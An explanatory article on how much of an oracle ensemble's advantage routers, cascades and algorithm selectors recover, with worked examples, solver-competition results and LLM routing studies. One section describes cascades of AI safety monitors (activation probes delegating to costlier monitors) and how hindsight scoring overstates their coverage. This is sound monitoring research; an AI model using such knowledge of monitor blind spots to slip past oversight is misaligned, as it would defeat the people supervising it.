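# How much of an oracle ensemble's advantage routers and monitor cascades recover

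## What is an oracle ensemble, and how is recovery of its advantage measured?

An oracle ensemble is a set of AI models, problem-solving programs or safety monitors that an evaluator credits, on each task, with the result of whichever member did best. Its score is what the set could achieve if a selector always picked the right member. No deployed system can do that, because the right member is known only after all of them have run and somebody has marked the results. A real selector has less information, so it recovers only part of the oracle's advantage over always using the member that is best overall. The size of that part has to be measured, and researchers in combinatorial problem solving were studying it long before current language models existed.

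Those researchers call the hypothetical perfect selector the virtual best solver, while researchers working on language models more often call it the oracle. Rice first posed the selection problem in 1976 as finding a mapping from problem instances to algorithms that gives the best expected performance. *ASlib* (Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the potential gain with the 2014 SAT Competition, a contest between programs that look for an assignment of true and false values satisfying a logical formula. The best of 35 programs solved 77% of the 300 instances in one track. Choosing the best program for each instance would have solved 92%.

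Similar figures now exist for language models. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, the best single run on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, solved 29%, while 57% (165 of 290) had been solved in at least one run by any model. Epoch AI advised readers who wanted to use a model on such problems to go by the 29%, and treated the 57% as a hint of what later models might do reliably. Newer models have since passed both figures on their own.

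### A worked example

Suppose three models, A, B and C, attempt ten mathematics problems in algebra, geometry and counting. In the table, a 1 marks a correct answer. The last column is for a router, a learned rule that sends each query to one model before any model has answered. This router sends algebra to A, geometry to B and counting to C.

| Task | Kind | A | B | C | Oracle | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
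| 1 | algebra | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | algebra | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | algebra | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | algebra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | geometry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | geometry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | geometry | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | counting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | counting | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | counting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

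Model A, with 6 correct answers, is the best single model: the one member with the best average over all tasks, and the baseline that a selector must beat. The oracle gets 9. The difference of 3 tasks, or 30 percentage points, is the oracle gap. The router gets 7, and its recovered fraction is its gain over the best single model as a share of that gap:

recovered fraction = (selector − best single) / (oracle − best single) = (7 − 6) / (9 − 6) = 1/3

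A recovered fraction of 0 means the selector gains nothing, and 1 means it matches the oracle. The fraction is negative when the selector makes results worse. For example, a router that sent both geometry and counting problems to C would get 5 tasks right, for a recovered fraction of −1/3.

Solver researchers often use the mirror image, because they measure cost (usually running time), where lower is better. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, score selectors by the share of the gap that remains:

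remaining gap = (selector − virtual best) / (single best − virtual best)

Here 0 matches the oracle, 1 matches the single best solver, and anything above 1 is worse than always using that solver. The router in the table fails on 3 tasks, the oracle on 1 and model A on 4, so the remaining gap, measured in failures, is (3 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 2/3. The recovered and remaining shares of the gap always add up to 1 when both use the same measure. The organizers of the 2017 contest originally scored entries in the opposite direction and converted the results for their report, so an unexplained "0.4" in this literature can mean that a selector recovered 40% of the gap or 60% of it.

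### Where the gap comes from

On any task that model A solves, the oracle succeeds too, and the difference between them is zero. On a task that A fails, the oracle does better only if B or C succeeds. Averaged over tasks, this gives an identity that Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove for any pool with right-or-wrong scoring:

oracle gap = P(the best single model fails and at least one other member succeeds)

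Those tasks are 4, 6 and 7 in the table. Tasks that the best model solves add nothing to the gap, and neither do tasks that no model solves. The gap comes from complementarity, the extent to which members of a pool succeed on different tasks. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) write in *Automated Algorithm Selection* that the gap is large when the algorithms that are best on some instances do quite poorly on others.

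Disagreement between models is alone a poor guide to the oracle gap, since much of the disagreement may come from weaker models failing where the best one succeeds. In a pilot with four small models, Shihab and colleagues found that pairs of models differed in correctness on 51% of a set of science questions and 46% of a commonsense test, yet the oracle gap was 10 points on the science questions and 26 on the commonsense test.

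A real selector's gain is calculated the same way, as its rescues (tasks the best single model fails and the selector gets right) minus its losses (tasks the best single model solves and the selector gets wrong). The router in the table rescues tasks 6 and 7 and loses task 9. In the same pilot, a selector that took the most confident model's answer rescued 10% of arithmetic problems and lost 13%, so it scored 3 points below the best single model.

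All of this depends on knowing which single member is best, and that can be unclear. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) ran fourteen recent models on 294 questions and found that five different models scored best, depending on the scoring rule and the language of the questions. The choice of baseline also depends on the data used to pick it. The organizers of the 2015 solver contest chose the single best solver on training and test problems together. The 2017 organizers first chose it on the test problems and later corrected the results by using the training problems.

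Studies with several datasets must also choose whether the baseline is one model for all datasets or one model per dataset. A single model for all datasets is easier to beat. Shihab and colleagues use one model per dataset, fixed in advance on separate data. If an evaluator instead picks the best model for each dataset from the test results, the baseline becomes a coarse oracle.

### What hindsight, a signal and a trained router can each give

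A router's recovered fraction can be low because of the information it is given as well as how it was trained. Suppose the router in the table is given only the kind of problem. Its best rule sends algebra to A (3 right of 4), geometry to B (3 of 3) and counting to A (2 of 3), for a total of 8. No rule based on the kind alone can match the oracle's 9, because tasks 1 to 4 are all algebra and only task 4 needs model C. The trained router got 7, two fewer than the oracle. It missed one of those two tasks because the kind of problem wasn't enough to route it correctly, and the other because it had learned the wrong rule for counting problems.

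Shihab and colleagues turn this into a general framework. A pre-answer signal is whatever information is available before any candidate model has responded, such as the text of the query or a task label. Write R for a model's result on a random task (1 if correct, 0 if not) and Z for the signal. Measured against the accuracy of the best single model, there are then three gains to keep apart:

- The oracle gap is the average over tasks of the highest R in the pool, minus the best single model's accuracy. It is what the pool could give in hindsight.
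- The signal-restricted gain is the average over values of Z of the highest success probability that any one model has given that value, minus the same accuracy. It is what the best possible rule could get from the stated signal.
- The realized gain is the accuracy of a trained router on unseen tasks, minus the same accuracy.

They come in a fixed order:

realized gain ≤ signal-restricted gain ≤ oracle gap

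The signal-restricted gain is never negative, because a rule can ignore the signal and always call the best single model. It also never exceeds the oracle gap, since a rule must choose one model for all tasks that share a signal value, while the oracle can choose a different model for each task. The realized gain can be negative. A router trained on limited data can send tasks away from a model that would have solved them, and so do worse than always calling the best single model.

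The signal-restricted gain is exactly zero when the best single model is the best choice at every value of the signal, which can happen even when the pool's oracle gap is very large. The gain equals the full oracle gap only if, for each value of the signal, some model succeeds whenever any member does. In the table, geometry and counting meet that condition, but algebra does not.

A large oracle gap shows that complementary answers exist, but not that anything in the query reveals which model has the right one. Nor does a router that gains nothing prove that the signal is empty, since a different learner or more data might have extracted something. Settling either question requires the signal-restricted gain. When the signal is a short list of categories, an evaluator can estimate this gain, with confidence limits, by adding up the best model's successes in each category, as above. When the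 signal is the full text of a query, no such sum is available, and studies usually report only the oracle gap and the realized gain. The best trained router that Shihab and colleagues tested recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of the oracle gap, depending on the dataset, but their data don't show how much of the remainder any router could have recovered from the same text.

The ordering holds for any signal a system has. A post-answer signal, such as a test result or a model's confidence in its response, may support better choices than the query alone, but the system must first incur the cost of generating the responses.

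The oracle also needs a more exact definition when models answer with some randomness. Recording one run per model and task gives a single-draw oracle, which counts lucky runs as ability. This oracle can exceed what any router that commits to one model per query can achieve, according to *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026). An expected-performance oracle instead picks the model with the highest success probability on each task and is credited only with that probability. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition to argue, from a pool of 21 models, that ordinary benchmarks understate what language models can do.

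### Two weaknesses of the ratio

Dividing by the oracle gap makes results from different pools comparable, but when the gap is small, a few answers can change the result a lot. In the pool of strong reasoning models studied in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, selection could add only an estimated 1.27 percentage points to the best single model's accuracy. On a test of 300 questions, one more correct answer would add a third of a point, which would raise the recovered fraction by about 0.26. Shihab and colleagues call the ratio unstable in such cases and report it only when the lower confidence limit of the gap is above zero.

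The recovered fraction has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit, so a selector can score far below zero when the single best solver is close to the virtual best. *On the Evaluation of (Meta-)solver Approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2023) examines selectors on 15 collections of problems, using the recovered fraction under the name "closed gap". On one collection of travelling-salesperson problems, the single best solver solved 99.65% of what the virtual best solver did. RF, a selector that uses a random-forest classifier to predict the best solver, solved more than 90% of that collection, just over 5 percentage points behind another selector, ASAP, but its closed gap was −19.16. RF's total over all 15 collections was −18.14, and without that one collection it was +1.01. Amadini and colleagues suggest either introducing a "virtual worst solver" to give the score a lower limit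 of −1, or dropping the single best solver from the formula and comparing a selector directly with the virtual best.

The other weakness of the closed gap is that it depends on the performance measure used to compute it. Solver contests often use a penalized running time that counts every timeout as ten times the time limit. With that penalty, the selector SUNNY-original (0.489) ranks above autofolio (0.469). In the preprint of the same paper, Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022) computed the closed gap from the same underlying data without the tenfold penalty, and autofolio (0.471) ranked above SUNNY-original (0.441). ASAP ranked first both times, but its lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.11 to 0.015.

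A different kind of score can rank selectors very differently from the closed gap. Among the six selectors in the original comparison, ASAP was the best and RF the worst by closed gap, but they swapped places under the scoring of the MiniZinc Challenge, a constraint-solving contest that compares entrants pairwise on every problem. RF was faster on 11,983 problems and ASAP on only 3,618, but ASAP solved more problems in total, and RF's wins were often on easy ones. Amadini and colleagues think ASAP can fairly be considered the better system here, which seems right for a user who minds an unsolved problem more than a few lost seconds. The closed gap doesn't show which of these matters more to a given user, and it is much easier to interpret with the three raw scores beside it.

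### Routers, cascades and safety monitors

A router chooses a model once, based on the query. A cascade runs a cheap model or monitor first and sends some cases on to a more expensive one. In the formal setup of *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026), a router maps an input's initial features to one of several classifiers, while a cascade decides at each stage whether to stop or defer to the next, more powerful classifier, and collects more information along the way.

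A safety monitor is a classifier, activation probe or language model that scores inputs, outputs or actions for harm. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Since the model computes them anyway, running the probe takes almost no extra compute. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the compute. The largest prompted language models still did better, but running one on every interaction of a widely used system is very expensive.

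That is the reason for putting monitors in a cascade. The general idea is older. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a 2001 object detector by Viola and Jones that used a low-compute first layer to reject most negative examples. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for safety monitoring. A probe scores every input, a delegation rule determines whether to call a more compute-intensive monitor (the "expert"), and a merging rule either replaces the probe's score with the expert's or averages the two. The paper calls the benefit of a call its delegation value, which is the probability the expert assigns to the correct label minus the probability the probe assigns to it. Delegation value measures rescues (positive) and losses (negative) by degree. Like the oracle's choice, it depends on the true label, so a running system has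 to estimate it.

Claims about AI oversight can depend on an unstated oracle. If a capability assessment credits a group of models with every task that any of them solved, its score is what someone could get by knowing which model to ask or by checking every answer. A developer who reports that either a probe or a language model flags nearly all harmful cases has also measured the pair in hindsight. In deployment, the language model can catch a case the probe misses only if the delegation rule passes that case on.

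## How much of the gap did selectors close for combinatorial solvers?

The winners of two open competitions, held in 2015 and 2017, closed on average a little under two thirds of the gap between the single best solver and the virtual best solver. Results varied widely across collections of problems. On some, the best entry came close to the virtual best solver, while on a few, most entries did little or no better than the single best solver.

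### From Rice's problem to SATzilla

Rice (1975) set out the problem in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a Purdue University technical report that appeared a year before the published version. The earliest practical methods that Kerschke and colleagues cite came more than two decades later, in 1997 and 2003.

In the 1990s researchers also tried the simpler method of running several algorithms on the same problem. *An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) took the idea from the economics of risk. Just as an investor can lower risk by holding several assets, a "portfolio" of algorithms divides computing time among several methods so that one very slow run does less damage.

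Such a portfolio doesn't always help. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, a 1997 paper that went online in 2013, Gomes and Selman (2013) tested four randomized search strategies on completing a Latin square, a grid in which no symbol appears twice in a row or column. On many versions of the task, one strategy was better than the others throughout, so combining them gave no benefit. On an empty 20-by-20 grid, however, one strategy was better at finding quick solutions and another was better at long searches. With two processors, the best portfolio was two copies of the strategy that was better at long searches. With 20 processors, it was 20 copies of the quick one, because at least one copy was likely to finish quickly. So running several copies of one algorithm can work better than mixing different algorithms, even when neither is always better.

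A parallel portfolio needs no information about the problem, but it uses computing time on every algorithm it runs. SATzilla, a system for the logical-formula problems of the SAT Competition, instead tries to predict which solver will be fastest. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011) report in *SATzilla*, first published in 2008, that the first version took two second places and one third place in the 2003 competition. The 2007 version won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze. According to Lindauer and colleagues, the competition later banned portfolio solvers for several years to put the focus back on individual solvers.

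### How SATzilla chooses a solver

Before SATzilla is used on new problems, its builders run every candidate solver on a training set and record the running times. They also compute features of each problem, such as the number of variables and the number of clauses (the conditions that a solution has to satisfy). For each solver, they fit a regression model that predicts the logarithm of its running time from these features. Xu and colleagues found that using the logarithm was very important because running times on hard problems vary so much. They also drop some solvers from the pool, because the predictions are imperfect and having one fewer solver to choose from can improve the results.

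Given a new problem, SATzilla goes through four steps:

1. It runs one or two "pre-solvers" for a short, fixed time. If one of them solves the problem, SATzilla stops.
2. It computes the features. If this fails or takes too long, it runs a backup solver that the builders chose for such cases.
3. It predicts the running time of every solver in the pool.
4. It runs the solver with the shortest predicted time. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best one.

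The first step avoids computing features for easy problems. It also makes SATzilla partly a cascade, since the system acts on a post-answer signal (whether the pre-solver finished) before making any prediction. The remaining steps work like a router.

Suppose SATzilla's models predict 40 seconds for solver A, 900 for B and 3,000 for C, so it runs A. If A takes 70 seconds and B would have taken 50, the wrong choice wastes 20 seconds. If A runs out of time and B would have finished, the problem goes unsolved. A selector trained as an ordinary classifier counts both mistakes equally. *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) explains how the 2011 version of SATzilla avoids this. For each pair of solvers, 99 decision trees vote for one of the two, and each training problem is weighted by the difference in their performance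 on it. SATzilla then runs the solver with the most votes across all pairs.

The same paper gives the share of problems solved in each of the three categories of the 2011 SAT Competition. The last column below shows the recovered fraction calculated from those figures, with an oracle that chooses among the same solvers as SATzilla.

| Category | Best single solver | SATzilla 2011 | Oracle | Recovered fraction |
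|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% | 0.94 |
| Crafted (designed to be hard) | 49.7% | 66.0% | 73.7% | 0.68 |
| Application (industrial) | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% | 0.29 |

Xu and colleagues report lower figures of 90.1%, 53.2% and 27.7%. They measured the gap between each category's gold medalist and an oracle over all entrants. In the random and crafted categories, the medalist was itself a portfolio system, 3S, which is a harder baseline than any single solver.

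The gap was smaller on industrial problems, partly because the solvers in that category performed so similarly. Removing the competition's winner from SATzilla's pool lowered the share of problems solved by only 0.4 points. SATzilla also recovered little of this smaller gap, which the solvers' similarity alone doesn't explain. The time spent computing features probably explains little of it either. Although it was longest on these problems, it averaged 159 seconds, or 3% of the 5,000-second limit. A plausible reason is that when solvers are very alike, the few problems that only one of them can solve have little in common that a model could learn.

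How often a selector uses a solver is a poor guide to that solver's value. In the random category, a pre-solver called EagleUP accounted for about half of the problems SATzilla solved. Other solvers could have handled nearly all of those problems, so SATzilla lost only 2.2 points without EagleUP. In the crafted category, SATzilla lost 8.1 points without Sol, which had ranked 11th of 24 solvers there, because Sol solved problems that SATzilla would otherwise have failed.

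### The 2015 and 2017 competitions

SATzilla's results come from its own developers and mostly from one kind of problem. The two competitions that Lindauer and colleagues describe compared selectors from several research groups on a wider range of tasks. Each scenario consisted of a set of problems, their features and every solver's recorded performance on every problem, so the organizers could score any choice of solver by looking up the result.

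The 2015 competition had 13 scenarios, seven of them from SAT. Entrants submitted complete programs, and the organizers trained each one for up to 12 hours of processor time per scenario. They then tested each program on ten splits of the data into training and test problems. Entrants did not know the splits in advance. The final ranking combined three measures: the number of problems solved, the time lost by not choosing the best solver, and PAR10, the average running time with the tenfold penalty for timeouts. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, each unsolved problem counts as 50,000 seconds, so PAR10 depends heavily on avoiding timeouts.

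The 2017 competition had 11 scenarios, at most two from any field. Eight were new to the entrants, and the organizers disguised the names of the problems and solvers. Three scenarios measured the quality of a solution instead of the time needed to find it. Entrants trained their systems on their own computers and submitted only their choices for a single set of test problems. They could submit schedules, which run several solvers in sequence with a time limit for each, and most entrants used these for pre-solving.

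The 2015 winner, a newer version of SATzilla called zilla, left 0.344 of the PAR10 gap and so recovered about 0.66. Two other entries did slightly better on PAR10 alone, leaving 0.341, and all eight closed more than half of the gap. The 2017 winner, ASAP.v2, left 0.38 and recovered 0.62. The organizers found no statistically significant differences among any of the 2015 entries or among the best six of 2017, but with so few scenarios their tests could easily have missed real differences.

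Simple selectors achieved much of this performance. The organizers of the 2015 contest ran two that used a problem's features to predict how each solver would perform and then chose one solver, with no pre-solving or tuning. These left 0.375 and 0.407 of the PAR10 gap, so they recovered around 60% of it, and the winner's more sophisticated system added a few percentage points. Giving another entry, AutoFolio, four times as much training time reduced its remaining gap only from 0.341 to 0.334.

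The 2017 entries were much less even. Two of them, AS-RF and AS-ASL, left average gaps of 2.10 and 2.51, far worse than always using the single best solver. AS-ASL, which came last, used a tool that automatically searches for a good machine-learning model. Two versions of zilla's successor left 0.93 and 0.96 because of a bug, and a corrected version submitted after the deadline left 0.57. The median of the eight official entries was 0.75, so a user who picked one without knowing the results could easily have recovered a quarter of the gap or less.

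### Why some scenarios were much harder than others

The table shows how much of the gap remained in selected scenarios, for the best entry in each and for the median entry.

| Scenario | Task | Best | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT11-RAND (2015) | random logical formulas | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| PROTEUS-2014 (2015) | constraint problems | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| SAT12-ALL (2015) | mixed logical formulas | 0.27 | 0.38 |
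| SAT12-RAND (2015) | random logical formulas | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| SAT11-INDU (2015) | industrial logical formulas | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| CSP-Minizinc-Obj-2016 (2017) | constraint problems, scored by quality | 0.02 | 1.59 |
| SAT03-16_INDU (2017) | industrial logical formulas | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| OPENML-WEKA-2017 (2017) | choosing a machine-learning algorithm | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Average of all 2015 scenarios | | 0.31 | 0.41 |
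| Average of all 2017 scenarios | | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The range is similar to the one in the survey by Kerschke and colleagues, where leading selectors for combinatorial problems closed between 25% and 96% of the gap. The column of best results takes the best entry on each scenario, so it shows the results of an oracle over selectors rather than those of any one entry. Lindauer and colleagues calculate that such an oracle would have left 29% of the gap in 2017, while the actual winner left 38%. No entrant knew how to choose the best system for each scenario, and the differences between systems were large. In 2015, zilla had an average rank of 1.4 on the SAT scenarios but 6.5, out of eight entries, on the others.

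The hard scenarios were hard for different reasons. On SAT11-INDU, even the single best solver had an average PAR10 score of 8,030 seconds, well above the 5,000-second limit. When problems need that much time, a schedule that gives some of it to a second solver often does more harm than good. On SAT12-RAND, most of the best solvers were highly random, and the organizers had recorded only one run of each. Cameron and colleagues later showed that the virtual best solver often looks better than it is under these conditions. Lindauer and colleagues advised against using SAT12-RAND for research on selection.

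In OPENML-WEKA-2017, selectors had to choose one of 30 machine-learning algorithms for each of 105 datasets, and the virtual best choice improved on the single best algorithm by a factor of only 1.02. Six of the eight entries closed at most 5% of this gap. To check whether there was anything to learn, the organizers trained a simple selector on 100 random splits of the data. It closed no more than 10% of the gap on half of the splits and did worse than the single best algorithm on 18%. On the competition's own split, it closed 32.5% of the gap, which would have beaten every entry. With so few datasets, the result depended heavily on which ones were in the test set.

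Chance also affected who won. On CSP-Minizinc-Obj-2016, ASAP.v2 left only 0.025 of the gap, while the median entry left 1.59. Because the system's training involves random choices, the organizers reran it with 1,500 random seeds and found that the probability of a score that good was 0.466%. With its median score there, ASAP.v2 would have come third overall. Its average remaining gap would have been between those of the original third and fourth places, 0.43 and 0.57, so it would typically have recovered roughly 43% to 57% of the gap instead of 62%. Chance probably affected the 2015 figures less, because they average over ten divisions of the data.

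The field made little visible progress between the two competitions. On SAT12-ALL, the only scenario used in both, the best remaining gap was 0.27 in 2015 and 0.31 in 2017. But the 2017 scenarios were more varied and mostly unfamiliar, so a similar average score may reflect some improvement.

### A selector for the travelling-salesperson problem in 2026

In *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced expert-designed features with a neural network that takes the cities' positions as input. For each of five solvers, the network predicts the length of the tour that solver will have found after 10 or 60 seconds, relative to the others. The selector picks the solver with the shortest predicted tour. After training on 700 problems, it closed 73.3% of the average gap in tour length on 300 test problems at the 10-second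 limit and 65.8% at the 60-second limit.

Measured by the average rank of the chosen solver among the five, the same selector closed −1.8% and 48.4% of the gap. The first figure is negative because the baseline changes with the measure. At 10 seconds, CLK had the lowest average cost of any single solver, but MAOS had the best average rank, at 1.945. The selector's average rank was 1.948, very slightly worse than MAOS's, although it clearly beat CLK on average cost. *ST-GNN-AAAS* (2026), a selector that chooses solvers for successive points in time on the same kind of problem, reports the share of the rank gap it closes, so its results aren't comparable with the 73%.

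The 60-second result depends on very few problems. By then MAOS had matched the oracle on 289 of the 300, so a selector could beat MAOS on only 11. The selector found a better tour than MAOS on 9 problems and a worse one on 4.

Both headline figures are also likely to be too high. Li and colleagues trained 14 versions of the selector, each with a different error measure, and chose the best version for each time limit by its results on the test problems. For this reason, they describe their further analyses as exploratory. In their published averages, the median version closed about 32% of the cost gap at 10 seconds and 21% at 60 seconds. The error measure that did best at 10 seconds did worst at 60, where it widened the gap by 59% and gave the same results as always running a third solver, LKH. The published data don't show whether a developer who had to choose a version before seeing the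 test results would have done well.

Other evaluations include an oracle less obviously. Some selectors first choose a family of algorithms and then a member of that family. Zhang, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Partition Scores Are Not System Scores*, point out that evaluators often score the first choice by assuming the second will be the best member of the family, which a deployed system would still have to identify. On PROTEUS-2014, this scoring put the two-step selectors 33 points ahead of selectors that chose directly from all the algorithms. When a trained rule made the second choice, the lead fell to 20 points. In four of ten comparisons across five benchmarks, the two-step selector lost its lead and fell behind, although three of those deficits were small.

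### Selecting one solver or running several

A user could match the virtual best solver by starting every solver at once and stopping at the first solution, if the solvers didn't slow each other down. On a shared machine they do, because they compete for memory and processor caches. Earlier studies had only simulated parallel runs from records of solvers running alone. Kashgarani and Kotthoff (2021), in *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?*, measured actual parallel runs.

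The study used all 39 solvers from the main track of the 2018 SAT Competition and 381 of its 400 problems, on a machine with 32 cores. It compared running the solvers alone and in groups of 10, 20, 30 and 32 with using two selectors that each chose a single solver. One selector predicted each solver's performance separately, and the other predicted the difference in performance between each pair of solvers. The recovered fractions below are calculated from the study's PAR10 scores, where lower is better.

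| Method | PAR10 | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Single best solver | 17,586 | 0 |
| Selector, separate predictions | 13,004 | 0.55 |
| Selector, pairwise predictions | 12,588 | 0.60 |
| 10 solvers in parallel | 13,062 | 0.54 |
| 20 solvers in parallel | 17,099 | 0.06 |
| 32 solvers in parallel | 21,674 | −0.49 |
| Virtual best solver | 9,256 | 1 |

Running 10 solvers together was about as good as selecting one, and running 32 was considerably worse than running the single best solver. The main reason was timeouts, which rose from 47% of runs when solvers ran alone to 69% in groups of 10 and 86% in groups of 32. The result for 10 solvers is also optimistic, since it assumes the user already knows which 10 of the 39 to run.

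The comparison favors selection in one respect, because Kashgarani and Kotthoff left out 19 problems whose features they couldn't compute within two hours. A real selector would have needed a backup solver for those. Their result also applies only to solvers that share a machine. Kerschke and colleagues note that a parallel portfolio on separate hardware typically comes very close to the virtual best solver in elapsed time, but running 39 solvers this way would take 39 times the computing resources of running one.

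## How much of a measured oracle gap is luck that no selector could recover?

Suppose two identical models each have a 50% chance of answering any given question correctly, independently of each other. Both fail on about a quarter of the questions, so a single-draw oracle, which counts a question as correct if either model's recorded answer is correct, scores about 75%. A router's choice between the models makes no difference, so any router scores about 50%, the same as the best single model, and the whole 25-point oracle gap is luck.

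Now suppose the models are specialists. Model A succeeds 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, and model B does the reverse. Each still averages 50%. The single-draw oracle scores 91%, since both models fail on 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of questions. An expected-performance oracle, which always picks the model more likely to succeed, scores 90%. Only 1 point of this 41-point gap is luck. As a share of the measured gap:

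luck share = (single-draw oracle − expected-performance oracle) / (single-draw oracle − best single)

The share is 1 for the identical models and about 0.02 for the specialists. An evaluator with only one run per model can't calculate this share, because a gap with no luck in it can produce the same oracle score. Two perfectly consistent models that each solve half of the questions, with half of their successes in common, would also give a single-draw oracle of 75%.

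A selector that commits to one model can recover at most the part of the oracle gap that isn't due to luck, though a system that runs several models and can recognize a correct answer can recover more. Where researchers have recorded repeated runs, luck has accounted for about 5% to 57% of the gap.

### Solvers that make random choices

*Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) identified luck as a source of measured oracle gaps in research on solvers. Many solvers make random choices, so their running time on the same problem varies between runs. If a solver's running time follows an exponential distribution with an average of 700 seconds, the fastest of ten independent copies takes 70 seconds on average, while a selector that has to choose one copy in advance still averages 700 seconds.

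Cameron and colleagues ran each of 21 randomized solvers 50 times on each of 50 random logical formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run. To imitate the usual single-draw oracle, they drew one run per solver on each formula and took the fastest. For the expected-performance oracle, they picked the solver with the best average over its 50 runs on that formula. The scores below are PAR10, the penalized running time used in solver competitions.

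| Method | PAR10 (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Single best solver | 21,350 |
| Expected-performance oracle | 8,367 |
| Single-draw oracle | 5,961 |

The usual gap is 15,389 seconds, and 2,406 of those seconds, or 16%, are luck. Consider a hypothetical selector with a score of 10,000:

against the single-draw oracle: (21,350 − 10,000) / (21,350 − 5,961) = 74%

against the expected-performance oracle: (21,350 − 10,000) / (21,350 − 8,367) = 87%

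Even a perfect selector would recover only 84% of the usual gap, so about half of this selector's apparent shortfall comes from the choice of oracle.

Cameron and colleagues found that the bias grew with the number of randomized solvers and shrank as they averaged over more runs. They say one randomized solver is enough to cause it if the pool has at least one other solver. The size of the bias depends on how often randomized solvers win. They made up 81% of the oracle's choices on random formulas, 21% on formulas designed to be hard and only 4% on industrial ones. Luck therefore can't explain much of SATzilla's low recovered fraction of 0.29 on industrial problems.

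The 16% figure doesn't carry over to other collections of random formulas either. Cameron and colleagues note that the best selectors had closed 95% of the usual gap on a 2011 collection and 26% on a 2012 one. Luck can't have made up much of the 2011 gap, unless the selectors recovered some of that luck by running more than one solver. If luck made up 16% of the 2012 gap, excluding it would raise the recovered fraction only from 26% to 31%. Luck would have to make up about three quarters of the 2012 gap to explain the whole shortfall.

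### Language models with repeated runs

The same distinction applies to language models, which usually choose their words with some randomness. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, works it out for a single question. Let p₁ to pₖ be the probabilities that each of k models answers correctly, and let p* be the highest of them. If the models succeed or fail independently:

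expected-performance oracle = p*

single-draw oracle = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

luck = (1 − p*) × P(at least one of the other models succeeds)

Chen calls this last quantity a premium because a system can obtain it only by calling more than one model. It is zero if some model always succeeds or if only one model ever succeeds.

The independence assumption matters because the single-draw oracle's score depends on how often the models succeed together. If two models each had a 50% chance of success, the oracle would score 50% if they always succeeded on the same occasions and 100% if each succeeded exactly when the other failed. The assumption seems to hold fairly well on average. When Chen combined the models' actual responses run by run, the oracle scored at most 0.27 points below the figure from the formula.

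Chen used 30 recorded responses per question from each of 11 open models on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

| Test | Expected-performance oracle | Single-draw oracle | Luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.98% | 99.35% | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 | 87.71% | 91.26% | 3.54 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 82.69% | 87.79% | 5.10 |

Luck appeared on 13 of the 500 GSM8K questions, compared with 113 of 500 on MATH-500 and 73 of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. On those questions, it averaged 14 to 16 points on each test. The harder tests had more luck overall because they had more questions that no model could answer reliably but several could answer sometimes.

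The best single model scored 96.32% on GSM8K, so the oracle gap was only 3.03 points, 12% of which was luck. The amount of luck also depends on the pool. On GPQA-Diamond, it was only 0.55 points in a pool of three sizes of Qwen2.5.

This luck can't be measured with only one response per question, because every estimated probability is then either 0 or 1 and the two oracles have the same score. On GPQA-Diamond, Chen's estimate of luck was 3.56 points with 5 responses per model and 5.10 with all 30. Even 30 responses tend to give too low an estimate, because the model with the highest success rate in a sample has often been a little lucky.

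Chen's follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, measured a pool of three models, two of them strong reasoning models. On MATH-500, the best single model scored 96.13%, the expected-performance oracle 97.40% and the single-draw oracle 97.99%. Luck, the difference between the two oracles, was only 0.59 points. It still made up 32% of the gap between the best single model and the single-draw oracle, because the stronger models also left little for a selector to gain.

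When the gap is this small, one set of runs can be misleading. For one pair of these models, the single-draw oracle scored from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending on which of the 30 runs was used. The lowest score is below the better model's 96.09% average.

Running the smallest reasoning model three times and counting a question as correct if any run succeeded gave 97.99%, the same as running all three models once. The expected-performance oracle beat the best single model, so the models did differ in ability on some questions. But a high any-correct score alone isn't evidence that models complement each other, since one model can sometimes reach it through repeated attempts.

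### Correcting the oracle with a limited number of runs

Most evaluators can't afford 30 or 50 runs per model. If they average the runs they have and credit each question with the highest average, the oracle is still too high. Fowler and colleagues give an approximate formula for the bias:

bias ≈ σ × √(2 ln L / G)

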